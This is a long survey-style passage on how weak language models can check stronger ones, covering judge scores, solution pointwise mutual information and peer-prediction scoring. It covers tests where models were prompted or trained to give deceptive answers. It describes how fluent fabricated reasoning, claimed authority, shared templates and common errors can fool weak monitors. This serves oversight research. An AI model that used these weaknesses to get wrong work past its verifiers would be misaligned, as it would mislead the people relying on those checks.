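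In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, reasoning before each verdict, to study when judging works. The judges recognised correct solutions more reliably on easy problems, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty. It depended more on the solver, because stronger solvers made errors that were harder to detect. This is discouraging for using a small model to judge a deceptive model many times its size.

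A judge's problem-solving ability helped most on problems of medium difficulty. Extra ability made little difference on easy problems, and on the hardest ones it had little effect below a certain level. In some of these cases, GPT-4o was no more useful for filtering solutions than Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

Proofs by frontier models are a harder test. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses expert labels for 1,860 steps in olympiad solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Weaker judges marked nearly every step correct. The published scores imply that Llama-3.3-70B caught only about 10% of the incorrect steps, while Qwen3-8B, a newer and much smaller model, caught about 38% and accepted 93% of the correct ones. The labels count any step that depends on an earlier mistake as incorrect, so these percentages include inherited errors as well as original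 ones. Qwen3-8B still found some real faults in proofs by far more capable models.

### What visible reasoning does to a weak judge

A derivation gives the judge something to check, but it is also an argument for accepting the answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, measured its effect by having models judge each answer with and without the solver's reasoning. The solvers were three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1, and up to ten models served as judges. The study used 500 questions each from two factual datasets, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500.

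The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that six of the judges accepted, first without and then with the solution's reasoning. The MATH-500 figures come from a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers.

| Judge | NQ, answers by Qwen3-8B | MATH-500, answers by Qwen3-8B | NQ, answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
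|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 86 | 53 → 84 | 23 → 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 → 81 | 34 → 87 | 30 → 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 → 92 | 74 → 70 | 34 → 98 |
| GPT-4o | 30 → 29 | 1 → 9 | 17 → 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 → 23 | 83 → 87 | 18 → 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 → 8 | 70 → 54 | 12 → 63 |

Once the reasoning was visible, the two Qwen3 judges accepted more than 80% of the wrong answers in every column. They also stopped rejecting right answers on MATH-500, but Qwen3-14B's overall accuracy on the balanced set still fell from 80% to 56%. Llama-3.1-8B accepted most wrong answers there with or without the reasoning. Models were no more critical of their own work. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own NQ answers when it judged them immediately after answering, almost the same as when it judged them separately with the reasoning visible.

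Stronger judges made better use of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. On NQ, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 8% of the wrong answers, down from 29%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by about half. Part of the change came from rejecting more answers in general, since Claude also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. Its accuracy still rose from 76% to 84%, because most of the answers were wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 74%. On the balanced MATH-500 set, none of the three became more accurate.

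DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge, including Claude, which accepted 12% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 63% with it. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. A judge may therefore need to be clearly stronger than the solver to benefit from seeing the solver's reasoning. Unless the judge is that strong, it is safer to assume that it will accept more wrong answers when it sees the reasoning.

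The judge score may still be useful, because a general rise in acceptance need not change how the judge ranks solutions. If visible reasoning added 2 to every solution's score, the judge would accept far more solutions, but its AUROC would stay the same. Tu and colleagues recorded written verdicts, and counts of those can't show how much of the change in their experiments was such a shift and how much was a real loss of discrimination. Gulati and Wunder's judges also read full solutions and still ranked them well above chance. Hiding the derivation may help a weak judge catch wrong answers, but it also prevents the judge from finding faults in the argument.

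### Style, authority and wording

Smooth writing seems to help persuade a judge. In another experiment on NQ, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the number of bones in an adult skeleton, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The acceptance rate fell from 91% to 61% with Qwen3-8B as the judge and from 49% to 18% with GPT-4o. When all four statements were false, Qwen3-8B's rate fell further, to 48%, but GPT-4o's was slightly higher, at 23%. Putting the true statements at the end of the reasoning lowered the rates much less, to 86% for Qwen3-8B and 39% for GPT-4o. A fabricated derivation that flows well could therefore score higher than a sound one with an odd digression.

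Warning the judge only partly helps. *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts meant to reduce judges' bias toward superficial reasoning raised accuracy by up to 10% on factual tasks but made little difference on subjective ones.

One can test whether claimed authority influences the judge by adding a sentence such as "This follows the official solution" to the solution and scoring it again. A solver can write that sentence whether or not it is true, so a good judge should give it almost no weight. If the score rises substantially, the judge is relying on the claim.

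The wording of the request can affect the verdict more than anything in the solution. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 frontier models whether 1,099 proposals for machine learning research were methodologically sound, using conference reviewers' scores as labels. With a standard prompt, the models on average approved 74.0% of the weak proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. With a stricter prompt, which instructed them to assume low soundness unless the proposal was clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of the weak proposals and 36.2% of the sound ones.

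The average of the accuracy on weak proposals and the accuracy on sound ones was 58.9% with the standard prompt and 58.2% with the strict one. The strict wording mostly made the models reject more proposals of both kinds. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, so its verdicts contained no information, although the probabilities behind them might have. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62.7% to 69.3% on the same average, so strict wording can do more than increase rejections.

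Even the choice of verdict words can affect how often a model begins with a verdict. In Villuri and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B would do so on 51% of pairs when the labels were X and Y, and on 68% when they were 1 and 2. Anyone comparing judge scores across solutions should keep the prompt and verdict words fixed, or use the same set of wordings for every solution.

### Where judge scores are useful

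A judge score needs only one solution and one forward pass for each wording. Unlike average surprise, the score can change completely because of a single false line, if the model recognises the error. Asking for a separate verdict on each step can also show a human reader where to check.

Even an imperfect ranking can save a reader a lot of time. In Gulati and Wunder's GSM8K experiments, a reader who reviewed only the 5% of solutions with the lowest judge scores would have caught 12% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers, 26% of Gemma 3 12B's and 31% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Reviewing a random 5% would catch about 5%. Between a third and a half of the selected solutions would have been wrong, compared with 6% to 18% of all solutions.

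Judge scores can also make accuracy estimates from a small number of expert labels more precise. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats the scores as biased measurements, affected by factors such as prompt wording and a preference for longer text. The method estimates a model's accuracy from the labelled sample, then adjusts for how the sample's judge scores and other easily obtained signals differ from those of the full set. This made the estimates between 2.7 and 11 times as efficient across eight benchmarks. The method estimates the share of solutions that are right but doesn't identify which ones.

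With thousands of labels, it is possible to train a better detector than a plain judge score. Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier on the judge's internal activations, and when 5% of solutions were reviewed, it caught more errors than the judge score for every model and dataset. But when they trained it on one dataset and applied it to the other, with some changes in how the models ran, the judge score did better in five of six cases, all except Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. Llama's judge score also did worse on MATH than a much simpler detector, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.77. Gulati and Wunder had trained that detector on GSM8K using only seven surface features, such as the number of words and digits.

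## Pointwise mutual information between two solutions

Log-likelihoods and judge scores each need only one solution. If the solver can write several solutions to the same problem, we can also measure how much one helps the weak model predict another. Sound solutions may predict each other fairly well because the same mathematics constrains them all, whereas invented steps can vary widely. Some theory supports this idea, but direct evidence on full mathematical solutions is still missing.

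### Deriving the score

Let x be a problem, and let A and B be two solutions to it. Church and Hanks used PMI to study associations between words in 1990, as *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (2022) recounts, but it works for whole texts too. Putting the problem in the context throughout turns the earlier formula, log P(b | a) − log P(b), into the solution PMI:

PMI(A, B | x) = log P(B | x, A) − log P(B | x)

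Computing this score takes two passes through the weak model. The input to the first pass is the problem followed by B, and the input to the second is the problem, then A, then B. The score is the total log-probability of B's tokens in the second pass minus their total in the first.

Suppose B has 200 tokens and a log-likelihood of −240 given the problem alone. The table shows hypothetical results for an honest A and a fabricated one.

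| What comes before B | Log-likelihood of B | PMI | PMI per token | Perplexity of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | −240 | | | 3.32 |
| The problem and an honest A | −180 | 60 | 0.30 | 2.46 |
| The problem and a fabricated A | −228 | 12 | 0.06 | 3.13 |

A PMI of 60 means that the honest A makes B e^60 times as probable. This averages out to making each token of B 1.35 times as probable, against 1.06 times for the fabricated A. A would probably help mainly where B introduces a method or an intermediate result, because most of B's tokens are routine algebra that the weak model can predict anyway. Whether to rank by total or per-token PMI depends on how much the solutions vary in length.

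PMI cannot exceed the information content of either item (*A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience*, 2013). For B, that limit is 240, because A can at most raise B's probability to 1. If B's log-likelihood without A were −20, A could add at most 20. Solutions to easy problems are often predictable on their own, so the score has less room to separate good partners from bad ones.

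### Why the problem must be in both contexts

If the weak model weren't given the problem, it would have to infer from A what B is about. Almost any solution, even a fabricated one, would reveal the topic.

Suppose that B's log-likelihood is −310 with nothing before it, −183 after the honest A alone, and −232 after the fabricated A alone. The PMIs are now 127 and 78, so the fabricated A's score is 61% of the honest one's. About 66 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) of each score come from A being on topic, and without them the figure would be 20%. Putting the problem in both contexts removes most of this topic effect.

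*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) applies the same principle to a single solution. It measures how much information a chain of reasoning adds about the correct answer beyond what the question contains.

### Scoring a set of solutions

A low PMI between A and B doesn't show which of them is fabricated, since the definition treats the two alike. One needs a larger set of solutions, which one can score as follows:

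1. Sample n solutions from the solver separately, so that the solver never has one solution in its context while writing another.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of each solution given the problem.
3. Compute the log-likelihood of each solution given the problem and each of the others, and subtract the figure from step 2.
4. For each pair, average the PMIs from the two directions.
5. For each solution, average these pair scores over its n − 1 partners.
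6. Rank the solutions by the result, and treat the lowest as the most suspect.

This takes n² passes, which is 64 for 8 solutions and 1,024 for 32.

Step 4 is necessary because a real model's two estimates are seldom equal. In the example, A raised B's log-likelihood by 60, but B might raise A's by only 48, for an average of 54. Some of this asymmetry is error in the model's probabilities, and some arises because a computation is easier in one direction. If A contains the factors 89 and 97, a weak model has a fair chance of predicting their product, 8,633, in B, but predicting the factors from the product is much harder.

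Averaging over partners makes the method depend less on any one comparison. Suppose there are four solutions, any two honest ones have a PMI of 60, and any pair that includes a fabricated one has a PMI of 12.

| Honest solutions out of four | Average for an honest solution | Average for a fabricated solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 | 12 |
| 2 | 28 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |

The honest solutions don't have to be in the majority, but there must be at least two, because a single honest solution among fabricated ones looks as isolated as they do. The table also assumes that fabricated solutions never resemble each other, and the method can fail badly when they share an error.

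### Where the estimator comes from

The score comes from peer prediction, a way of paying people for honest opinions when nobody can check them. Each person's payment depends on how well their report predicts someone else's report on the same thing. The original 2005 scheme required the organiser to know in advance how people's reports were related. This was feasible for ratings such as "good" and "bad" but not for written text.

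Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, used a language model to supply the missing probabilities. Their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) scores a review of a paper by the log-probability of another person's review given the first:

GPPM score = log P(B | A)

GPPM does not subtract log P(B). Reviewers can't change how predictable another reviewer's review is, so the subtraction would not change their incentives. A second version, GSPPM, scores how much more a review helps predict the other review than a synopsis (such as the paper's abstract) does, so repeating the abstract's content adds little to a reviewer's score.

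Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned the payment scheme into a measure of quality. Their Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM) subtracts the baseline, and a variant called GEM-S also puts the synopsis z in both contexts:

GEM = log P(B | A) − log P(B)

GEM-S = log P(B | z, A) − log P(B | z)

GEM-S has the same form as solution PMI, with a synopsis in place of the problem. Both papers first have a language model rephrase and summarise every text to remove differences in style, then estimate the probabilities token by token, as above.

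Experiments on reviews support the rephrasing and the synopsis. On about 180 student reviews of project proposals, the rank correlation with an instructor's grades was 0.30 for PMI on the original texts, 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S. The weak model can apparently be quite small. When Xu and colleagues used GEM to rank language models by the reviews they wrote, the ranking was nearly the same whether GEM used Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.1-70B (a correlation of 0.93). *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) found that peer prediction tended to beat judging on questions with known answers when the scoring model was small.

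Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness for derivations than for reviews. If two reviewers independently complain about the same missing experiment, the complaint is probably reasonable, but two solvers can easily make the same algebra mistake.

### Why sound solutions might predict each other

The hypothesis is that sound solutions have content in common because they must meet the same constraints, while fabricated steps vary. In the earlier problem of maximising abc, a complete solution must show that the product never exceeds 64 and that it reaches 64 when all three numbers are 4. For harder problems, many valid solutions also share intermediate values, lemmas and lists of cases. An invented lemma does not have to meet these constraints, so two invented lemmas are unlikely to match.

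This method works only if the solver produces at least two sound solutions whose reasoning overlaps, and if its fabrications vary between solutions. The weak model must also be able to use one solution to predict the other. If A contains a substitution that explains B's next four lines, but the model can't follow the substitution, conditioning on A will hardly change B's probability.

The hypothesis has a more basic difficulty. Xu and colleagues assume that two responses are independent given the full task, and solutions that the solver samples separately for the same problem meet this condition by design. Under the solver's own probabilities, P(B | x, A) therefore equals P(B | x), and the PMI is exactly zero for every pair of solutions, sound or fabricated.

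So a positive solution PMI has to come from the weak model's uncertainty about how this solver will answer the problem, which A reduces. This is less of a problem for GEM-S because an abstract leaves out most of the paper, whereas a mathematics problem usually determines its answer, even though the weak model can't work it out.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to a limited set of predictors. In an example that motivates this definition, someone intercepts an enemy's encrypted messages. Unlimited computation could decrypt them and reveal the enemy's plans, but the messages are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. A problem statement is rather like an encrypted message, and a good solution makes the statement's contents usable to a model that couldn't have solved the problem.

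A more capable weak model could produce lower PMIs, because it can predict more of B from the problem alone. The score should be most informative when the model can't solve the problem but can follow a solution. A also helps the weak model predict anything in B that it didn't already know, including the solver's notation, favourite methods and habitual mistakes. These raise the PMI along with the mathematics.

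### What the data processing inequality guarantees

Information theory has a rule that seems to protect the method against clever fabrications. Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the average of the PMI over all possible pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs. According to the data processing inequality, no function t applied to A can increase it:

I(t(A); B) ≤ I(A; B)

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, base a defence against manipulation on the rule that distorting an honest report can't increase the information it shares with another person's report. By the same reasoning, a fabricated solution that began as a sound one and lost some of its content should score lower on average.

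The inequality holds only on average, so the PMI of a particular pair can still rise. Suppose two people judge whether statements are true, each says "true" half the time, and they agree on 90% of statements. Their PMI is log(0.45/0.25) = 0.59 when they agree and log(0.05/0.25) = −1.61 when they disagree, so the mutual information is 0.37. If the first person then reverses a random 20% of their verdicts, agreement falls to 74% and the mutual information falls to 0.12, as the inequality requires. But if one of the reversed verdicts is on a statement where the two honest verdicts differed, the PMI for that pair rises from −1.61 to 0.39. A detector has to score particular solutions, so such cases can arise often.

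The inequality also assumes that the probabilities come from the true distribution. It fails for a limited predictor, as the encrypted messages show. Decrypting a message is a form of processing, and it makes the message far more informative to its reader. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. A solver could therefore raise a sound solution's score by explaining it better, or give a fabricated solution a higher score than a terse proof by writing in a style that is easy for the weak model to use.

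An imperfect model can predict less accurately after reading a relevant text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the pointwise version of usable information is negative when a model predicts better by ignoring its input. Solution A might have this effect on a small model if it is sound but written in unfamiliar notation.

Xu and colleagues do prove a version of the guarantee for GEM. Suppose one source of responses is a noisier version of another, and the language model's distribution for B is within ε of the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Given enough data, the less noisy source's average score is then at most ε below the other's. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) includes a related result, that a model's estimate of conditional mutual information approaches the true value as its distribution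 approaches the true one.

For long texts, ε could be large because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average error of 0.24 nats per token over 200 tokens gives an ε of 48, which equals the difference between the honest and fabricated PMIs in the worked example. The theorem also requires one of the two sources it compares to be a degraded form of the other, so it doesn't apply when a solver invents an argument from nothing instead of degrading a sound one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem needs a strong assumption, and they present the result as an intuition for why GEM could work.

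Collecting more samples doesn't remove the reliance on the model, either. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that certain guaranteed lower bounds on information, computed from N samples without assumptions about the distribution, can't exceed roughly the logarithm of N. Robertson and Koyejo extend this to a wider family of measures. By their formula, certifying 60 nats of shared information would take on the order of ten trillion pairs of solutions. Without that certification, a score can still rank solutions well, but a value of 60 nats is only the language model's estimate.

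They propose replacing the logarithm with a bounded measure. A model classifies pairs of responses as having the same source or different sources. The score is the share of same-source pairs it classifies correctly, plus the share of different-source pairs it classifies correctly, minus one. For example, shares of 80% and 70% give a score of 0.5. This method needs only the model's text output, and no single improbable token can dominate the score. For solutions to one problem, the classification question would have to be narrower, because a fabricated solution is usually just as clearly about the problem as a sound one.

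### Copied wording and different methods

Language models are good at continuing patterns already in the context, so two solutions can have a high PMI because they look alike. For example, both might call the sum of the numbers S, use the same headings, and end with the same sentence about having verified the answer. Suppose 40 of B's 200 tokens belong to such a template, and reading A raises the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.95. This adds 26 nats, more than twice the PMI of the fabricated solution in the worked example.

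If every solution follows the same template, all the scores rise by similar amounts and the ranking changes little. The ranking is less reliable when only some solutions follow the template. For example, a solver that writes its bluffs in a standard format and its real derivations more freely could easily get higher scores for the bluffs.

Rephrasing every solution first, as GPPM and GEM do with reviews, should remove some of the shared wording, but it is riskier for mathematics. A model asked to summarise the symmetry argument for abc might write "the maximum is 64, at a = b = c = 4", which deletes the invalid inference. It might also repair the argument. In the main GEM experiments, GPT-4o did the rephrasing, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B supplied the probabilities. Someone without access to a stronger model would have to use the weak one for both steps.

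Using several solvers from different model families would also make the solutions less alike in style. Xu and colleagues warn that GEM needs reference texts with original human content, and that if GPT-4o wrote all the reviews, GPT-4o might unfairly get the highest score. The same problem arises when all the solutions are sampled from one solver, because the solver's habits, including its habitual mistakes, will make its solutions more predictable from each other.

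The opposite error occurs when two valid solutions have little in common. The standard proof that abc is at most 64 uses the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, while the earlier proof uses a tangent line to ln x. Both include the value 64 and the point where all three numbers are 4, but the standard proof would hardly help a weak model predict the key inequality in the tangent-line proof. The invalid symmetry argument includes the same value and point, and its wording is more conventional. The tangent-line proof could therefore easily have a lower PMI with the standard proof than the symmetry argument has.

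Other ways of finding errors have a similar weakness. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a significant gap between how well language models detect errors in conventional solutions to mathematical word problems and how well they do so in valid alternative ones. They call this gap "conformity bias". *CLAWS* (2025) sorts mathematical solutions into typical, creative and hallucinated ones, so it avoids treating everything unusual as wrong. Solution PMI gives only a single score, so creative and hallucinated solutions can both score low.

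Sampling more solutions helps if a rare but valid method turns up more than once. Suppose two of eight solutions use such a method. They have a PMI of 60 with each other and 15 with each of the rest, so each averages 21, well above the average of 12 for a fabricated solution. If only one solution uses the method, its average is 15, which is hard to tell apart from 12. Ranking solutions by their highest PMI with any other solution, instead of their average, would give the rare pair a score of 60, but any two fabricated solutions that happened to match would score the same.

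### The nearest experiments

A limited literature search found no experiment that ranked complete mathematical solutions by solution PMI and checked the ranking against correctness labels. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It applies the same formula to full responses to mathematics problems, with the problem in both contexts, but uses the formula to train models and doesn't report how well it detects errors.

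In their method, three small models from different families answer a problem one after another, and each model sees the answers before its own. The last response, B, serves as the group's combined answer. Each earlier model then computes how much its own response A raises the log-probability of B. Finally, the model trains on its own response, with the strength of the update multiplied by a weight:

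weight = 1 / (1 + exp(PMI / 3))

A response with a high PMI already agrees with the group, so it changes the model little. A response with a PMI of zero gets a weight of 0.5, and one with a negative PMI gets more. If typical PMIs were as large as those in the worked example, the weight would be almost zero for the honest solution and 0.018 for the fabricated one. The weight therefore varies mainly among responses whose PMI is within several nats of zero.

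Training with the full method raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. It also did better than training on the majority answer in all nine combinations of model and dataset. These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of the PMI weight, because the two training methods also differ in other ways.

The setup also differs from the algorithm above in two ways that matter for detection. The last model sees A before it writes B, so a high PMI may only mean that the model copied from A. Each model also scores its own response, so the setup doesn't test whether an outside model could do the scoring.

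Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, score each step of a solution separately. They compute how much a step raises the log-probability of the correct final answer, then subtract the average rise for several wrong answers. If a step adds 1.5 to the correct answer's log-probability and an average of 0.4 to that of the wrong ones, its score is 1.1. The subtraction is sensible because a step that raises the log-probability of every answer equally scores zero. But the method requires the correct answer, so on its own it can't check solutions to problems without an answer key. They also found the scores noisy for the first steps of a solution, when the model is still very uncertain about the answer.

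A direct test of solution PMI would need several solutions per problem and labels from people who had read the reasoning. It should include sound and unsound solutions with the same final answer, since otherwise PMI might do no better than counting matching answers. Yeadon and colleagues' physics data comes fairly close, with three solutions to each question, but it has only two solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, which is far too few to estimate a detection rate.

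## Tests of mutual prediction against deceptive answers

Researchers have tested two scores closely related to solution PMI on answers that models wrote under instructions to deceive or cut corners. Both scores can separate good answers from bad ones without a stronger judge, but how well they do so depends heavily on which model does the checking and, for the first score, on how many of the answers are honest.

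### Paying for reports that help predict others

A conference talk on *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* uses a geometry puzzle to explain why peer prediction rewards people for reports that help predict other people's reports. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3, turning 4 times. The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, but that leaves out the turn added by going around the larger circle. Someone who knows this can guess that other people will say 3, while someone who believes the answer is 3 has no reason to expect a 4, so whoever predicts the other person's answer better probably knows more.

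This only works if people answer honestly. If they earn money for predicting others and for being hard to predict, their best plan is to predict carefully and answer the puzzle at random. A more robust design asks people only for their answers and has a third party make the predictions. Each person then earns more if their answer helps the third party predict everyone else's.

A person who knows something that nobody else knows still gains nothing by reporting it, and the whole group could still collude. The talk recommends a large and varied group to address both problems, but describes this as a heuristic and not a robust solution.

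### A small model as the third party

In the paper itself, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (January 2026) give every role to a language model. Several models answer a question Q, and a separate model, which can be much smaller, does the predicting. They call it the expert, though "predictor" is a better name for a model that may know very little. Answer Aₛ gets the score

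score(s) = Σₜ [ log P(Aₜ | Q, Aₛ) − log P(Aₜ | Q) ]

The sum runs over the answers Aₜ, and over the predictors if there are several. Each term has the same form as solution PMI. In the paper's example about the law of evidence, conditioning on one answer lowers the log-probability of another from −309.0 to −325.4, so the first answer scores −16.4 on that pair.

The prompt also contains three earlier questions and the same models' answers to them, so the predictor can pick up a model's habits as well as the content of its current answer. The algorithm as printed also pairs each answer with itself. The resulting term mostly reflects how unpredictable the answer was, which has nothing to do with its peers. In the example, this term contributes 15.9 of the top answer's total of 34.9, but removing it would not change the ranking. A second version of the algorithm leaves it out.

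The dataset has 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, all requiring free-form answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen report that the answers typically had 300 to 1,000 words, mostly reasoning, although their stated limit of 512 tokens leaves room for only about 400 words. In the main detection tests, the same model wrote both the honest and the deceptive answers, using different prompts. The deceptive prompt requested false but extremely convincing answers, and another pass removed any caveats that admitted the deception. Unlike most of the evidence so far, these tests cover answers that are known to be deliberately misleading.

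### What the honesty theorem assumes

Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove that if models are rewarded with these scores, honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium: no model can expect to gain by deviating from honesty while the others stay honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The proof uses the data processing inequality, so it covers a model that distorts what it believes without learning anything new about the other answers.

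The main assumption is that all participants and predictors share a prior, meaning they have the same beliefs about how the answers vary together. The predictor must also report the probabilities that follow from those beliefs. A model with 135 million parameters doesn't share a much larger model's beliefs about mathematics.

A second theorem shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium, with high probability, even when the beliefs differ, provided they all come from one population, disagreements within it are limited, and there are enough participants and predictors. Allowing different beliefs is more realistic, but most of the experiments used a single predictor, and a tiny model is hardly a random draw from the population of models it scores.

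Even when the assumptions hold, an honest model only reports what it believes, which can be wrong. The theorem also allows dishonest equilibria with equally high rewards. If every participant swapped "true" and "false", and the predictor knew it, the answers would predict each other just as well.

More importantly for detection, both theorems concern models that optimize for the score. They don't imply that a deceptive model will score low if it isn't optimizing for the score, as Qiu, Carroll and Allen acknowledge. Evidence that the score works as a detector therefore has to come from experiments.

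### Training with a 0.135B scorer

In the training experiment, Qiu, Carroll and Allen first weakened a model with 8 billion parameters by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. This lowered its accuracy from 50.8% to between 34.2% and 43.1%, depending on how long the training lasted. They then had SmolLM-135M, which has 0.135 billion parameters, score answers from several participants. Finally, they trained the weakened model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

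Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.7% in the model that had received the mildest deceptive training, and from 34.2% to 43.2% in the one that had received the most severe. At each of the three levels of damage, the model regained 50% to 60% of the accuracy it had lost. Training on a judge's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

This is a strong result for such a small scorer. It shows that the scores, averaged over many pairs, contained enough information to improve a model. They could still be too noisy to check a single solution. The accuracy figures count only final answers, so they don't measure whether the reasoning became sound.

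### Judges below chance, and inverse scaling

To test detection, Qiu, Carroll and Allen used predictors with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The participants were copies of Gemma2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma2-27B. They used a logistic regression on each participant's score to estimate whether the participant was honest, and they report the regression's cross-entropy loss. A lower loss is better, and always guessing a 50% chance of honesty gives a loss of 0.693.

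Judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction's loss instead fell as the gap between participant and predictor widened, a pattern Qiu, Carroll and Allen call inverse scaling. The method still worked well when participants were more than 100 times larger than predictors. Increasing the number of participants from 2 to 16 also improved detection.

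The judges were at a disadvantage because they had to answer with only a whole number from 1 to 10, so they couldn't reason first. A written grade also discards information that a judge score keeps by using the probabilities of the verdicts. Adding worked examples to the judges' prompts left the comparison much the same, but the paper doesn't include a judge score, which could well have done better.

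Two further checks support the main finding. The first used three honest and three deceptive models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. Each honest model had two honest peers and three deceptive ones, so it couldn't score well just by agreeing with the majority. The second used MisleadLM, a model that became misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive. The trends were similar in both. The first check also suggests that convincing falsehoods from different models predict each other rather poorly. Solution PMI relies on the same being true of fabricated derivations.

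### Does a weaker predictor really work better?

Qiu, Carroll and Allen explain inverse scaling by comparing the predictor to a juror who hears from an informant. A capable juror can largely work out the answer alone, but a weak juror depends on the testimony, which helps a lot if it is honest and does a lot of damage if it is false. The difference between honest and deceptive scores should therefore grow as the predictor gets weaker.

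We can check this logic with invented numbers. Suppose each answer is either true or false, and reading a source's answer quadruples the predictor's odds that the target gives the same answer. A weak predictor initially gives the target a 50% chance of answering truthfully, while a stronger one that can partly solve the problem gives it 80%. The source's score is the change in the log-probability of the target's actual answer.

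| Target's answer | Source's answer | Score with the weak predictor | Score with the stronger predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| True | False | −0.92 | −0.47 |
| False | True | −0.92 | −1.22 |
| False | False | 0.47 | 0.92 |

When the target is honest, an honest source outscores a deceptive one by 1.39 with the weak predictor and by only 0.63 with the stronger one, as the juror story implies. The story doesn't cover targets that give the false answer. With those targets, the deceptive source outscores the honest one by 1.39 with the weak predictor and by 2.14 with the stronger one. The stronger predictor assigned the falsehood a lower probability, so a source that repeats it gets more credit. A strong predictor might therefore do worse partly because it rewards shared falsehoods more.

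The paper's results with four participants fit this second explanation. When Mistral-7B predicted the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, honest answers scored higher if only one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher if two or three were. In the invented example, the stronger predictor also makes honest answers score higher with one deceptive participant out of four, and deceptive answers score higher with two. With SmolLM-360M as the predictor, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive participants, and the results were mixed with three.

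A more direct test of inverse scaling, reported in an appendix, paired each of six models as predictor with each of the six as participant, giving 36 combinations. In each combination, the participant gave one honest and one deceptive answer to every question. The honest answer scored higher an average of 73% of the time when the predictor was smaller than the participant and 65% when it was larger, compared with 50% by chance. This supports inverse scaling in general.

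The individual results are much less consistent. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two largest predictors, had the best average, ranking the honest answer higher 74% of the time. It also had the highest single result, 81%, on answers from a model about a fifth of its size. The mid-sized Qwen2.5-3B had the worst average, 58%, and it ranked Qwen2.5-7B's deceptive answers above the honest ones more often than not. Averaged over the six predictors, honest answers ranked higher about 70% of the time for participants with at least 1.5 billion parameters and 61% to 65% of the time for the two smaller participants. A very small model's honest answers are often wrong, so there may be less for any predictor to detect.

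These two-answer tests also have a theoretical problem. PMI is symmetric, so a predictor with consistent probabilities would give the honest and the deceptive answer nearly equal scores. The earlier questions in the prompt and the self-pairing term could each cause a small difference, but any large difference must come mainly from inconsistencies in the predictor's estimates. In the law example, one answer raised another's log-probability by 14.8, while the second raised the first's by only 1.3. Such inconsistencies evidently favour honest answers in most combinations, but the theorem gives no reason to rely on that.

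The evidence is even weaker for correct answers than for honest ones. The participants in this test were three small Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the correlation between each method's score and whether an answer was correct.

| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Written judge rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
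| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

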